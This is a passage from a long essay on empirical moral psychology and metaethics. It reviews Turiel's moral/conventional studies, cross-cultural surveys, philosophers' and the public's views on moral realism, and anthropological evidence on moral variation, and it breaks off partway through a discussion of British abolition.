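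These results are strong evidence against Kohlberg's account. Adults forbid both hitting and wearing pyjamas to school, so if children thought "wrong" just meant "forbidden", they would think a teacher's permission made either one acceptable. Turiel thinks children work out for themselves that hitting is wrong. They see that the victim is in pain, remember what pain is like, and compare what happened with what would have happened without the blow. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "it would be better if nobody were hurt" does not imply that people ought not to hit each other. The child needs a further premise, and Turiel does not explain where it comes from.

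Other researchers explain the results differently. The philosopher Susan Dwyer argued that children must be born with some knowledge of the distinction, because it appears so early and so widely. Shaun Nichols thinks children learn both sets of rules from other people, but treat rules against harm differently because suffering upsets them. Adults might also teach the difference directly, by saying "that hurts him" after a blow and "we don't wear those here" about pyjamas. So the task shows that children do not learn all prohibitions as rules of one kind, but they could still learn much of morality from the people around them.

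### Wrongs without victims

Turiel holds that moral wrongs involve harm, injustice or the violation of rights. In 1987 Richard Shweder, Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller challenged this by comparing orthodox Hindus in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar with Christians and Jews in Chicago. Both groups thought it morally wrong to kick a sleeping dog. The Hindus also thought it morally wrong for a son to have a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father's death, and for a widow to eat fish two or three times a week. The Americans saw nothing wrong with either.

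Turiel and his colleagues replied that the Hindus believed these acts were harmful. The Hindus thought that eating chicken would stop the father's soul from reaching salvation. They thought eating fish would increase the widow's sexual appetite, and that if she then had sex she would offend her husband's spirit. The two groups might therefore have shared the same concern about harm but disagreed about the facts, which is how realists explain many moral disagreements.

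Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, tried to rule out this explanation by using offensive acts with no obvious victim. They interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, relatively poor Recife and richer Porto Alegre. In each city they interviewed 30 university students, 30 poorer adults of about the same age, and 60 children aged 10 to 12, half from poorer families and half from richer ones. In one story, a car kills a family's dog and the family cooks and eats it. In others, a woman cuts up her old national flag to clean her bathroom, and a man has sex with a dead chicken before eating it.

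The interviewers asked whether the act hurt anyone, whether seeing it would bother the participant, and whether someone should stop or punish the person who did it. They also described two countries, one where people often did the act and one where they never did, and asked whether both customs were acceptable. The table shows the percentage of adults who said one of the customs was bad or wrong.

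| Adults | Pushing a child off a swing | Eating the family dog | Average for five offensive acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, poorer | 83 | 60 | 70 |
| Recife, students | 50 | 13 | 26 |
| Porto Alegre, poorer | 87 | 60 | 64 |
| Porto Alegre, students | 60 | 17 | 29 |
| Philadelphia, poorer | 87 | 57 | 63 |
| Philadelphia, students | 67 | 7 | 14 |

Social class made more difference than country. Only 10 percent of adults thought eating the dog might harm anyone outside the family, though another 23 percent thought it might harm the family, mostly by making them ill. The class difference remained when Haidt and colleagues counted only answers from people who said an act was harmless but would bother them. But the groups also differed in education and, in some cities, in race and religion, so it is unclear what explains the difference.

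In the dog story, the family did not kill the dog or cause it any pain, but most people said they would be bothered to see them eat it. Few people are bothered to see someone eat pork, although pigs suffer severely when slaughterhouses gas them. A person who condemns the family and approves of the slaughterhouse is not judging either practice by how much the animals suffer.

Turiel's supporters object to the question about punishment because people punish breaches of convention too. They also point out that Haidt and colleagues did not ask whether an authority could permit the acts. But the figures in the table come from a question about foreign customs, which is close to one of Turiel's. Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues later asked questions much more like Turiel's, about acts such as eating a pet dog and defecating in a Buddhist temple. Participants still gave the moral pattern of answers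 for many acts they called harmless.

Royzman, Landy and Goodwin (2014) offer a different defence in *Are good reasoners more incest-friendly?* They gave American adults a test of cognitive reflection, the tendency to question the first answer that comes to mind. People with lower scores were more likely to say that acts such as wearing pyjamas to work would be wrong even in a culture where everyone had agreed to allow them. Royzman and colleagues suggest that the poorer participants in the earlier study answered differently because they had trouble with hypothetical questions, not because they had different values.

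They did not test this by comparing richer and poorer people, and the results from Philadelphia count against it. Only 10 percent of the poorer adults there condemned a foreign custom of ignoring school uniform rules, compared with 7 percent of the students. Most of the poorer adults could evidently imagine that a different custom would make an act acceptable, but they did not think this was true of eating the family dog.

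Researchers also disagree about whether strong feelings can make people treat a rule as moral without thinking about harm. Nichols told participants about Bill, who spits in his glass at a dinner party before drinking from it. Many thought this would be wrong even if the hosts had said that guests could spit in their drinks. Nichols concluded that disgust had made a rule of etiquette seem independent of authority. But when Royzman, Robert Leeman and Jonathan Baron repeated the experiment, 71 percent of participants said that Bill's behaviour affected other people badly, and these participants were more likely than the rest to say it was wrong even with the hosts' permission. Disgust may therefore have mattered mainly because people think that disgusting the other guests harms them.

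### Harms that people excuse

Most of these studies used harms familiar from the playground, even when the participants were convicted murderers. In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) tested whether people would treat harsher acts the same way. They recruited 1,635 adults online. Each read two versions of a story, said whether the act was "OK" in each, and rated how bad it was.

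In one pair of stories, a ship's officer whips a drunken sailor five times. Participants were much more likely to accept this on a ship 300 years ago, when almost everyone approved of whipping, than on an American ship in 2004. The difference was smaller for slavery, which 11 percent said was OK in ancient Greece and Rome and 7 percent said was OK in the American South 200 years ago.

Other stories varied whether the law or someone in authority allowed the act. These are the percentages who called it OK:

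| Act | When allowed | When forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Abusing soldiers in training | 58 | 9 |
| Hitting | 52 | 14 |
| Spanking a violent pupil | 44 | 5 |
| Whipping | 22 | 6 |
| Abusing prisoners | 15 | 1 |
| Pulling hair | 14 | 4 |

These results show that causing harm is not enough to make people treat an act as wrong regardless of authority. More than half even excused hitting, the standard example of a moral wrong. But some of the differences have a simpler explanation. Someone who thinks rough treatment is acceptable training for commandos might still think a sergeant is wrong to use it against orders. Most participants also rejected whipping, prisoner abuse and hair pulling even when the authorities allowed them. The exact percentages are uncertain because, in most of the stories, people's answers depended on which version they read first.

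The philosopher Ben Fraser offered another defence of Turiel. He suggested that participants were applying the same principle throughout, that causing harm is permissible if necessary for a valuable enough purpose. Three centuries ago, whipping might have been the only way to keep lookouts sober. People may also trust military authorities to know how harsh training has to be.

Quintelier and Fessler (2015), in *Confounds in moral/conventional studies*, answer with an experiment they ran with Delphine De Smet. Both versions of their story took place on a cargo ship in 2010, under laws that allowed officers to punish sailors by whipping them or withholding food. In one version, whipping was the usual punishment and everyone aboard approved of it, while in the other the usual punishment was withholding food. Participants were more likely to permit whipping where it was customary, though it would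 hurt just as much on either ship. Their reasons did not suggest that they relied on Fraser's principle.

Quintelier and Fessler also criticize Turiel's own experiments. A child who hears that a school has no rule against hitting can still assume that the teachers disapprove and that the victim has not agreed to it. But if the school has no rule against pyjamas, probably nothing else makes wearing them wrong. Turiel's task may therefore compare an act that still breaks several conventions with one that no longer breaks any. To fix this, researchers would have to describe a school where everyone accepts hitting, including the children who get hit.

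A realist could accept that the victims' consent matters, since many people think consent can make a harmful act permissible. A sailor on a ship where whipping is customary may have known about the punishment when he joined. That knowledge could affect whether whipping him is wrong, even if there are objective moral facts.

In 2015 Daniel Fessler, Clark Barrett and colleagues reported that people judged harmful acts less bad when they happened long ago or far away. The acts ranged from slander to rape, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *How Time, Space and Authority Figures Influence Your Moral Judgment*. People who judge a distant rape less bad than a nearby one may still think both are wrong, so this result challenges Turiel less than if they had excused the distant one.

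### How far judgements follow the majority

Rules, authority and local opinion often change together, so it is hard to tell which of them affects people's judgements. Kimbrough and Thrasher (2025), in *Rethinking the moral–conventional divide*, separated them in two studies with 731 participants. The studies used six stories, five of which concerned moral matters. Each participant judged actions that fitted the local consensus about what was right and actions that violated it. Participants also estimated how other people would judge the same actions.

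Kimbrough and Thrasher also varied whether an authority endorsed the action, whether it harmed anyone, and whether it took place somewhere unfamiliar or at a distant time. In some versions of Turiel's theory, moral judgements can depend on these factors, so the researchers wanted to know whether consensus mattered independently of them.

In all six stories, participants judged an action more acceptable when local people approved of it. This was true even of harmful actions, though approval changed those judgements less. Local consensus had more influence in unfamiliar and distant settings. Endorsement by an authority made almost no difference.

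The finding about authority seems to conflict with the large effects Kelly and colleagues reported. But their stories often changed the law as well as a superior's orders, and people may take the law as a sign of what most people think. The story about whipping 300 years ago also mentioned general approval. Consensus may therefore explain some of what looked like an effect of authority or time. If so, Turiel's usual question about a teacher's permission could make moral judgements seem more independent of other people than they are.

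This evidence has limits. People can judge an act more acceptable than before and still think it wrong, so a shift in judgement does not show that participants thought consensus could excuse any harm. Participants who saw the local consensus change may also have guessed that the researchers expected their answers to change.

People may also use other people's opinions as evidence about what is right, without thinking that those opinions make it right. In *Rational learners and metaethics*, Ayars and Nichols report experiments in which people used the degree of consensus about a moral claim to infer whether it was universally true. Similarly, a person could become more tolerant of a foreign practice because they assume the local people know something about it that outsiders do not. This would also explain why consensus had more influence in unfamiliar settings. But a relativist would expect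 the same result, because on that view local standards help to determine what is right.

### Eating meat and harming animals

Quintelier and Fessler quote a passage in which Turiel, citing the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, uses vegetarianism as an example of a moral claim. Dworkin's vegetarian says that killing animals for food is wrong even though people everywhere do it and there is no consensus against it. The critic of industrial farming makes the same kind of claim about gassing pigs, and she would presumably give Turiel's moral pattern of answers. The defender might give either pattern or neither. If he thinks there is nothing wrong with pig farming, he can't say whether a change in the rules would make it stop being wrong.

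Children who choose to be vegetarian do not fit either pattern neatly. Cognition and Culture's *Meat-eating in the eyes of young vegetarians* introduces the question of how they judge other people. Researchers who interviewed such children found that they refused meat for moral reasons and thought it would be wrong to break their own commitment. The children also condemned others who had made a moral commitment to vegetarianism and then ate meat, but not people who had never made one. Children who ate meat did not condemn people without such a commitment either.

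These children seem to think a moral commitment binds only those who have made it. This may be their considered view, or they may be reluctant to condemn their friends and family. In either case, people can have a moral reason for refusing meat without applying the rule to everyone. Turiel's theory predicts that moral reasons and universal rules go together, as they do when children talk about hitting.

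People's reasons may also change with age. One study asked 479 children and adults, mostly British, whether it was acceptable to eat animals and animal products. Children of about ten focused more on moral concerns and adults more on convention, although the difference was small. Adults have had longer to learn the custom, but they may also have more practice in justifying what they eat, so the study does not show whether people come to understand the issue better as they grow up or learn to avoid it.

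### From classifying rules to moral truth

The philosopher Joseph Heath thinks many of his colleagues welcomed Turiel's findings because they did not want morality to be just another part of culture. If moral rules are like rules of etiquette, relativism seems to follow. But the task only shows how people classify rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that researchers in Turiel's tradition sometimes write as if classifying a judgement as moral showed that it was true. A racist who thinks interracial marriage would be wrong in every country, whatever the law, gives the moral pattern of answers, but the belief is still false.

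A realist can say that young children recognize the fact that pain gives people a reason not to hit. A conventionalist can say that the rule against hitting depends on society, but children learn it so thoroughly that they mistake it for an objective one that holds everywhere. Societies would have good reason to teach it that way, since the rule protects people better if children follow it when no teacher is watching. An error theorist would expect the same answers from children but call the belief behind them false. An expressivist can say, as Blackburn does about kicking dogs, that the child is expressing disapproval of hitting, including in schools that allow it.

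The experiments are more useful as evidence about what people mean by "wrong". If four-year-olds think that hitting would be wrong even if no rule forbade it, they probably do not use "wrong" to mean "against our rules". This is a problem for conventionalists who offer their view as a definition of the word, but not for those who, like Harman, want people to change how they use it. Surveys test the same question more directly by asking people whether both sides of a moral disagreement could be right.

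Some philosophers doubt that moral judgement is a distinct kind of thinking. Sackris argues that people simply treat some norms as more important than others, and that the context in which they think about a norm may matter more than its content. Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, describe how doubts about Turiel's distinction led many researchers to study social norms in general, from queuing to preparing food.

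Even if people use the same mental processes to judge manners and morals, that would not show that both are conventional, just as learning arithmetic from a teacher does not show that arithmetic is conventional. If most people treated gassing pigs as a matter of local custom, that would not refute moral realism either, because a realist could say that they had misclassified it.

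## What philosophers and the public believe about the status of morality

Turiel's task tests indirectly whether people think morality is objective, but researchers can also ask them directly. Philosophers' answers are easier to interpret than the public's because philosophers know what the positions are.

### How philosophers divide

The PhilPapers Survey ran online in 2009 and again in October and November 2020. In 2020 the organizers invited 7,685 philosophers, including permanent and tenure-track staff in six mostly English-speaking countries and philosophers elsewhere who publish in English. Of these, 1,785 (23 percent) completed the survey. More than half of the respondents worked in the United States, and four in five described themselves as analytic philosophers. The results are therefore weak evidence about the views of philosophers who write in other languages or belong to other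 traditions.

According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 1,719 respondents answered the general question about moral realism. Of these, 62 percent accepted or leaned towards realism and 26 percent accepted or leaned towards anti-realism. A more detailed question drew 1,024 answers:

| Position | Accept or lean towards it (%) | Accept or lean towards it and no other (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalist realism | 32 | 28 |
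| Non-naturalism | 27 | 24 |
| Constructivism | 21 | 18 |
| Expressivism | 11 | 8 |
| Error theory | 5 | 4 |

People could endorse several positions, so the first column counts some of them more than once. In the second column, the two realist positions add up to 52 percent, 10 points less than support for realism on the general question. Different groups answered the two questions, but part of the gap may come from the word "realism", which the general question did not define. A constructivist who thinks that some moral claims are true could call that view realism, even if their truth depends on what rational people would agree to. So perhaps only a little over half of these philosophers believe in stance-independent moral truths.

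The detailed question also left out relativism and conventionalism. A conventionalist would have had to pick the nearest option or write in another answer, so we can't tell how many philosophers think social norms make moral claims true.

Philosophers' support for moral realism changed little between 2009 and 2020. It rose from 56 to 60 percent in departments like those surveyed in 2009, and from 55 to 56 percent among people who took part both times.

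### What expert opinion is worth

Philosophers have had more opportunity than most people to consider the arguments of Mackie, Harman and Street, and more than twice as many favour realism as reject it. Someone without time to study the arguments could reasonably give this some weight.

The realist majority among philosophers is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because their views are not independent. If they were, and each philosopher who took a side on the general question had only a 51 percent chance of being right, a split of 1,067 to 449 would turn even odds into odds of more than ten billion to one for realism. Nobody should be that confident. Philosophers study under one another, read the same books and mostly grew up in similar societies. If many of them are realists because it seems to them that slavery is wrong whatever anyone thinks, the survey has counted one intuition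 about a thousand times. An anti-realist who can explain that intuition away does not need to answer each philosopher separately.

People also choose their specialities partly because of what they already believe. Among philosophers who favoured either theism or atheism, 78 percent of specialists in the philosophy of religion favoured theism, compared with 17 percent of others. Few atheists would take this as strong evidence that God exists. Similarly, people who already think that moral questions have answers may be keener to spend a career on them.

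Some of these opinions may not be very firm either. Of those who took a side on cognitivism, the view that moral judgements can be true or false, 80 percent favoured it when the question came before one about whether concepts are innate, and 61 percent did when it came afterwards. The organizers had not predicted this difference and say it could be a fluke. They don't offer the survey as a guide to the truth, because they think it unclear whether philosophers tend to converge on the truth.

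The survey is better evidence against the idea that realism is a naive view people abandon once they study the subject than it is evidence that realism is true, for which it is only weak support. It does even less to settle the dispute about pigs, since the same philosophers were divided over whether eating animals is permissible.

### Robbery, pyjamas and Frank Sinatra

The best-known study of the public's views, Goodwin and Darley's *The psychology of meta-ethics* (2008), used a small and unusual sample of 50 Princeton undergraduates. They read 26 statements of four kinds. Some were factual, such as that Boston is further north than Los Angeles, and some were ethical, such as that robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is morally bad. Others concerned conventions, such as not wearing pyjamas to a seminar, or tastes, such as whether Frank Sinatra was a better singer than Michael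 Bolton. The students said how strongly they agreed with each statement and whether it was true, false or an opinion.

The experimenter then chose five statements that each student felt strongly about, two of them ethical, and told the student that someone else had disagreed. The student could answer that the other person was surely mistaken, that perhaps neither was mistaken, that the student might be mistaken, or something else.

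Goodwin and Darley combined the answers into a score from 1 to 3. Students who called a statement true and said that anyone who disagreed was mistaken scored 3. Those who called it an opinion and thought that neither they nor someone who disagreed had to be mistaken scored 1. On average, factual statements scored 2.91, ethical ones 2.56, conventions 2.00 and tastes 1.34. A second experiment with 76 people, nearly all of them Princeton students, asked whether there could be a correct answer instead of whether the statement was true. The order was the same, but the difference between ethical statements (2.60) and factual ones (2.70) was small enough to be due to chance.

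These averages describe moral beliefs the students held strongly. Their answers varied widely across the full set of ethical statements. The table gives percentages from the first stage of each experiment, with two rules of the road for comparison.

| Statement | First experiment: "true" | Second experiment: there can be a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Robbing a bank for a holiday is bad | 61 | 83 |
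| Cheating on a lifeguard exam is wrong | 58 | 83 |
| Conscious racial discrimination is wrong | 54 | 79 |
| Giving anonymously to charity is good | 36 | 51 |
| Assisted death is permissible | 8 | 17 |
| Abortion is permissible | 2 | 22 |
| Stem cell research is permissible | 2 | 24 |
| Driving round a blind corner on the wrong side is wrong | 86 | 83 |
| Driving through a red light is wrong | 80 | 86 |

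Only 13 of the first 50 students put all the ethical statements in the same category. Students were more objectivist about claims they agreed with strongly, but strength of agreement doesn't fully explain their answers. They agreed fairly strongly that stem cell research was permissible, yet almost none of them called that claim true. Students who based their ethics on God also gave more objectivist answers.

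More students called it true that driving on the wrong side of the road is wrong than called any ethical statement true, including one about opening fire on a crowd. Which side to drive on is a matter of convention, but the students' answer is sensible because claims that depend on a convention can still be true. This suggests a problem with the method, since we cannot infer that students who call a moral claim true think it is stance-independent.

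In *Revisiting Folk Moral Realism*, Pölzler (2016) argues that this study and three other early ones show that ordinary people are realists about some moral issues and anti-realists about others, a combination researchers call metaethical pluralism. The four studies had seemed to show that ordinary people are realists.

### Consensus and distant cultures

People's answers also depend on how many others they think agree with them. Moss, Montealegre and colleagues, in *Signaling (in)tolerance*, describe a 2012 study in which Goodwin and Darley found that students were more likely to call a moral claim objectively true if they thought most people in their society accepted it, even after accounting for how strongly the students themselves agreed. Telling students that more people accepted a claim also made them more inclined to treat it as objectively true.

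The students treated widely accepted moral claims as more objective. Ayars and Nichols suggest that consensus could be evidence of objective truth, since people who can all perceive the same fact should tend to agree. The students were not saying that agreement makes moral claims true, so the result does not support conventionalism. A conventionalist thinks that the wrongness of robbery depends on a society's norms, however many people condemn it.

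None of the ethical statements in Goodwin and Darley's 2008 experiments concerned animals. If the pattern holds for animals too, people would probably be objectivists about torturing a dog for fun, which nearly everyone condemns, and relativists about eating pork. They might become more objectivist about pork if the critic's campaign succeeded.

In 2011, Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues asked people about moral disagreements with someone from their own culture, with a member of an isolated warrior tribe, and with an alien who cared only about making pentagons. People were more likely to say that both sides could be right when the other side was the tribe member or the alien. The researchers compared this to talking about the seasons. People say "it's summer" without thinking about the other hemisphere, but they accept that it is winter there when reminded of it. On this interpretation, people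 are objectivists mainly because they have not thought about very different ways of life.

Paulo Sousa and colleagues challenged this in 2021. They found that participants assumed people from distant cultures did not fully understand the acts in question. If so, participants who said both sides could be right may not have thought the two sides were disagreeing about the same thing. Moss and colleagues find this challenge convincing, although it removes a result that their own theory could have explained. Other researchers had already replicated Sarkissian's pattern in children, so the dispute is about how to interpret the pattern.

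### A longer and more careful survey

Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, tried to make sure that participants understood the questions. They recruited 172 people online and at an American college, and excluded 55 who had rushed, failed checks or copied their explanations from websites. They first taught participants the difference between making a moral judgement and making a claim about the nature of morality. Participants then chose between short descriptions of six theories, and between metaphors such as moral facts being "discovered" or "cultural inventions". They also chose which other subject morality most resembled, such as mathematics, religion, social convention or personal taste.

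In another task, participants considered two people from the same culture who disagreed about a moral claim. Those who said that one of the two must be wrong then considered people from different cultures who each agreed with their own society. This follow-up separates cultural relativists from realists, which Goodwin and Darley's question could not do.

In the tasks about morality in general, 77 percent of answers were anti-realist, as were nearly 90 percent in the tasks about particular issues. The two most popular views were that moral truth depends on the beliefs of one's culture and that it depends on the beliefs of the individual. Many participants gave both answers at different times. Pölzler and Wright counted divine command theory as realist, so the percentage of answers that favoured realism without God was even lower.

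Pölzler and Wright acknowledge that most of their tasks offered more anti-realist options than realist ones. In the task about theories, two of the six options were realist, so someone choosing at random would pick a realist option a third of the time, and 32 percent of participants picked one. Participants clearly were not all guessing, because 30 percent chose non-cognitivism (roughly, expressivism) and only 4 percent chose error theory. In a separate study, the task about disagreement also gave sensible results for other subjects, with mostly realist answers about science and mostly anti-realist ones about taste. Still, a person with no firm view would usually have been counted as an anti-realist.

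Some of the results are hard to believe. Only 2 percent of answers about racial discrimination in hiring were realist, but participants were considering the claim that such discrimination "is not wrong", and the negative wording may have confused some of them. Even after being taught the difference between moral judgements and claims about morality, only 35 percent of the students in the sample sorted all 14 practice sentences correctly at the first attempt, although most of the rest improved when they tried again. The results cast serious doubt on the idea that everyone is a realist, but they don't give a reliable figure for how many people are not.

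### What objectivism signals

Moss and colleagues suggest that people use claims about objectivity to show how far they will tolerate disagreement. They tested this in five studies of Americans. In the first, 210 people read an answer that someone called John had supposedly given to an earlier survey. Some read the objectivist answer, that only one side of a moral disagreement can be correct, and others read the relativist answer, that each side can be correct by its own standards. Those who read the relativist answer thought John was more tolerant, more empathic and morally better, and were keener to have him as a neighbour or friend. In the second study, 200 people judged both a relativist and an objectivist. The results were similar, but people also thought the objectivist took morality more seriously.

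The third study used 44 specific issues and varied whether the person being judged agreed with the participant. When they disagreed, participants thought relativists had better characters. When they agreed, participants slightly preferred the character of objectivists, perhaps because objectivists seemed like more dependable allies. In both cases, participants thought relativists were more tolerant. So if the critic tells the defender that pig farming is objectively wrong, he will probably think less of her than if she had said it was wrong by her standards. Another critic of pig farming might think more of her for calling it objectively wrong.

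People seem to know this. In the fourth study, 352 participants answered whether both sides of a dispute could be right, first honestly and then as if they wanted to impress someone. They gave more relativist answers when that person disagreed with them than when that person agreed.

In the fifth study, Moss and colleagues told some of the 1,094 participants that a person who agreed or disagreed with them would see their answers. This made no difference to their answers. The participants may not have cared what a stranger thought, or concern for reputation may have little effect on the answers people normally give. The theory explains well how people react to objectivists, but there is no direct evidence yet that it explains why people become objectivists.

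### Whether people understand the question

In their review *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism*, Pölzler and Wright (2019) argue that many of these studies may not have measured beliefs about objectivity at all. One reason is that people with different theories can give the same answer. For example, Harman is a relativist, but he could say that someone from his own society was mistaken about pig farming, and Goodwin and Darley would then count him as an objectivist.

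People may also answer a different question from the one researchers meant to ask. Someone who says it is "true" that stem cell research is permissible may mean only that they approve of it. Someone who says that neither side need be mistaken may mean that the issue is difficult, that both sides have good reasons, or that people should be polite about it. In Goodwin and Darley's first experiment, one student imagined that the other person was thinking of police officers firing at a criminal. The researchers excluded answers like this, but they could identify them only when students explained what they had in mind.

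Moss and colleagues found direct evidence of misunderstanding. In an additional study, they told participants explicitly that a person's view applied to all moral issues. Even so, 42 percent said that the view of at least one person they read about applied only to some issues.

Many people may also have no opinion about whether morality is objective until a researcher asks. Pölzler and Wright's survey reduces some of these problems, but teaching people six theories may lead them to form a view they did not have before. *Moral Reality and the Empirical Sciences*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by Pölzler, reports that he finds the existing studies inconclusive. If anything, he thinks they suggest that people do not consistently experience morality as objective.

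### Arguments that start from ordinary belief

These findings matter to philosophy because realists such as Enoch and David McNaughton assume that morality seems objective to ordinary people, and treat this as some evidence that it is objective.

The surveys make the first assumption doubtful as a claim about all of morality. But realism requires only that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's stance. If people are objectivists about robbery and racism but relativists about abortion, a realist can base the argument on the first two. Pölzler and Wright's survey casts doubt on even this narrower version, since most of their participants gave anti-realist answers about every issue.

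Enoch could reply that how people argue is better evidence than which theory they choose from a list. Most English speakers follow grammar rules they could not state. Similarly, a person might tick "both people are right" and still pass Enoch's tests, such as the one about being raised to accept slavery. This reply is fair, but it would be more convincing if Enoch had tested his predictions on people who are not philosophers.

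Pölzler and Wright suggest that the presumption may now favour anti-realism. That would follow only if how morality seems to people is evidence of how it is, and in their review they call every version of this argument doubtful. If we have no reason to trust people's impressions when they favour realism, we have none when they favour anti-realism.

The causes of these impressions are another reason for caution. In experiments the review describes, people became more objectivist when researchers made them feel disgust, reminded them of death or strengthened their desire to punish. None of these influences seems relevant to whether morality is objective. However, it is unclear how many of the results would replicate, and philosophers can answer that they rely more on arguments than on first impressions.

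What people mean by moral claims matters as much to error theorists as to realists, because both think that people who make such claims are trying to state objective truths. If many people who call something wrong mean only that it is wrong by their society's standards, what they say may well be true. This would help conventionalists such as Harman, who would have to ask fewer people to change how they use moral words.

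Pölzler and Wright raise the possibility that moral claims do not all work the same way. Perhaps people who condemn murder mean to state an objective fact, while people who condemn smoking in public places do not. In that case, the defender could think that torturing pigs for fun is objectively wrong and that eating pork is a matter of personal standards, without misusing the word "wrong". The critic would then have to show that what happens to pigs on farms is more like torture than like smoking in public.

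## How moral norms vary between societies and change over time

Anthropological and historical records show how much moral views differ between real societies and how they have changed, whereas surveys about moral disagreement usually ask people to imagine someone from another culture. Mackie used the variety of moral codes to argue against objective values. Some realists argue for objective values by citing changes such as the abolition of slavery, which they see as moral learning.

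### Seven rules in sixty societies

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They used game theory, including Lewis's work on coordination and Skyrms's on dividing a cake, to identify seven kinds of cooperative behaviour. If the theory is right, people everywhere should regard all seven as morally good.

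Their evidence came from an archive of ethnographies, which are first-hand studies of societies. They chose 60 societies from around the world, found 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms, and recorded whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. This gave them 962 observations, of which 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who reportedly admired people who stole openly because it showed they feared no one. In seven other passages, ethnographers reported that the Chuuk valued respect for property.

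| Behaviour | Societies with evidence that people thought it good (%) |
|---|---|
| Respecting others' property | 90 |
| Helping relatives | 78 |
| Helping one's group | 73 |
| Returning favours and injuries | 72 |
| Respecting superiors | 58 |
| Being brave | 53 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 15 |

Ethnographers may not have mentioned every value a society held, so the gaps in the table do not show that anyone rejected these values. Curry and colleagues found more of the seven values in societies that had more pages in the archive. The figure for dividing resources is low partly because they did not count general praise for sharing.

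These results are good evidence against the idea that societies could approve of anything. But they are weaker evidence of moral agreement than 961 out of 962 might seem, because the coders treated a mere mention of "property rights" as a sign that people approved of them. They also did not record how strongly people held a value or what they did when two values conflicted. Curry and colleagues had the impression that some societies put family before group while others did the reverse, and that some insisted on revenge while others gave it up to keep the peace.

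Broad categories can also hide serious disagreements. Almost every society had property, but societies differed over who could own what, and some allowed people to own other people. A slave owner and an abolitionist can both believe in respecting other people's property, so a researcher coding their views could give them the same score.

In a comment published with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom objected that morality covers more than cooperation. People everywhere have moral views about sex and about how to treat the dead. Bloom pointed out that when a man has sex with a pig, people's outrage has nothing to do with how well he cooperates. None of the seven behaviours concerns the treatment of animals, so societies could agree on all of them and still disagree completely about animal farming.

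In 2024 Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the research to 256 societies by using software to count words associated with each of the seven values. They again found most of the values in most societies, with small differences by region and by how societies got their food. This method covers far more text than human coders could read, but it is even less able to show whom a rule protects.

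Experiments can show how people in different societies apply a shared value. Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran economic games in 15 small-scale societies and published the results in 2001 and 2005. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money with an anonymous partner, and if the partner refuses, neither gets anything. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money among the Machiguenga of Peru, who almost never refused a low offer, to more than half among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Some people in New Guinea refused offers of more than half, probably because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation to repay it. Offers tended to be higher where people traded more in markets and relied more on cooperating with people outside the family.

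So even if every society values fairness, people can disagree about what a fair offer is, and their daily lives explain some of that disagreement. This fits Mackie's suggestion that moral views follow ways of life. A realist can answer that the games measured what people expected and were used to, not what they would, on reflection, have considered right.

### Brandt and the Hopi

Richard Brandt, whose work Harman relied on, studied the Hopi of Arizona in the 1940s. He learned that Hopi children sometimes caught birds and kept them tied to a string as toys. The play was rough and the birds seldom lived long, but an informant told Brandt that nobody objected. Most white Americans would have called this cruel.

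Brandt looked for a factual belief among the Hopi that would explain the difference, such as that birds feel little pain or that animals receive some reward after death. He found none, and concluded that the two groups had different basic attitudes towards animal suffering. In terms of the hen example, they agreed about the probability and intensity of the suffering but gave it different moral weights.

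John Doris and Alexandra Plakias used this case in *How to Argue about Disagreement* (2008) to argue that realists cannot explain every such disagreement by ignorance, bias or bad reasoning.

Because old ethnographies are rarely detailed enough to settle the matter, Doris and Plakias also used experiments on honour in the United States. In one, Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett sent employers letters from an invented job applicant who admitted killing a man in a fight. The man had boasted in public of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée. Employers in the South and West replied more sympathetically than those in the North, but there was no such difference when the applicant's crime was stealing cars. Doris and Plakias doubted that northerners knew some fact about the killing that southerners did not, or that either group reasoned worse.

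Michele Moody-Adams objected that an outsider can rarely be sure that two cultures understand an act the same way. Brandt may have failed to ask about the belief that mattered, or his informants may not have told him. They may also never have thought hard about the birds, much as people who love their dogs can eat pork for years without wondering how pigs die. A realist could then treat the Hopi attitude as an oversight, but would have to treat many Americans' attitude to pigs the same way.

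The case is still some evidence that people can agree about the facts but disagree about how much an animal's pain matters. It is also compatible with the results on cooperation. The Hopi were one of the 60 societies that Curry and colleagues studied, and the ethnographies showed that they valued five of the seven behaviours.

### What ended slavery in the British Empire

Attitudes to slavery are the most common example of a moral view that changed. *It's Only Natural!* (Blunden, 2025) describes how widely people once took slavery for granted. By one estimate, 95 percent of the world's people in the eighteenth century were still slaves, serfs or in some other kind of bondage.

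Slave owners in ancient Greece admitted that slavery was miserable for the slaves, and people have argued that it is unjust since at least Aristotle's time. These arguments led to no lasting campaign against slavery until the eighteenth century. New information about suffering cannot explain that change, so something else must have made people more willing to act on the arguments.

Economic interest is one possible explanation for changes in moral norms. The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain turned against slavery when its Caribbean colonies were becoming less valuable. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that British slavery was still profitable and expanding when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. If Drescher is right, the ban is hard to explain by economic self-interest.

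Blunden gives the economy a different role. People believed that nobody would work beyond what they needed to survive unless forced to, and that without forced labour there would be no surplus to support industry, science or government. Abolition therefore seemed to threaten civilization. As wage labour spread, this became harder to believe. Campaigners could also point to small trials of free labour in Barbados, Trinidad and Sierra Leone, and supporters in Parliament called abolition a "mighty experiment".

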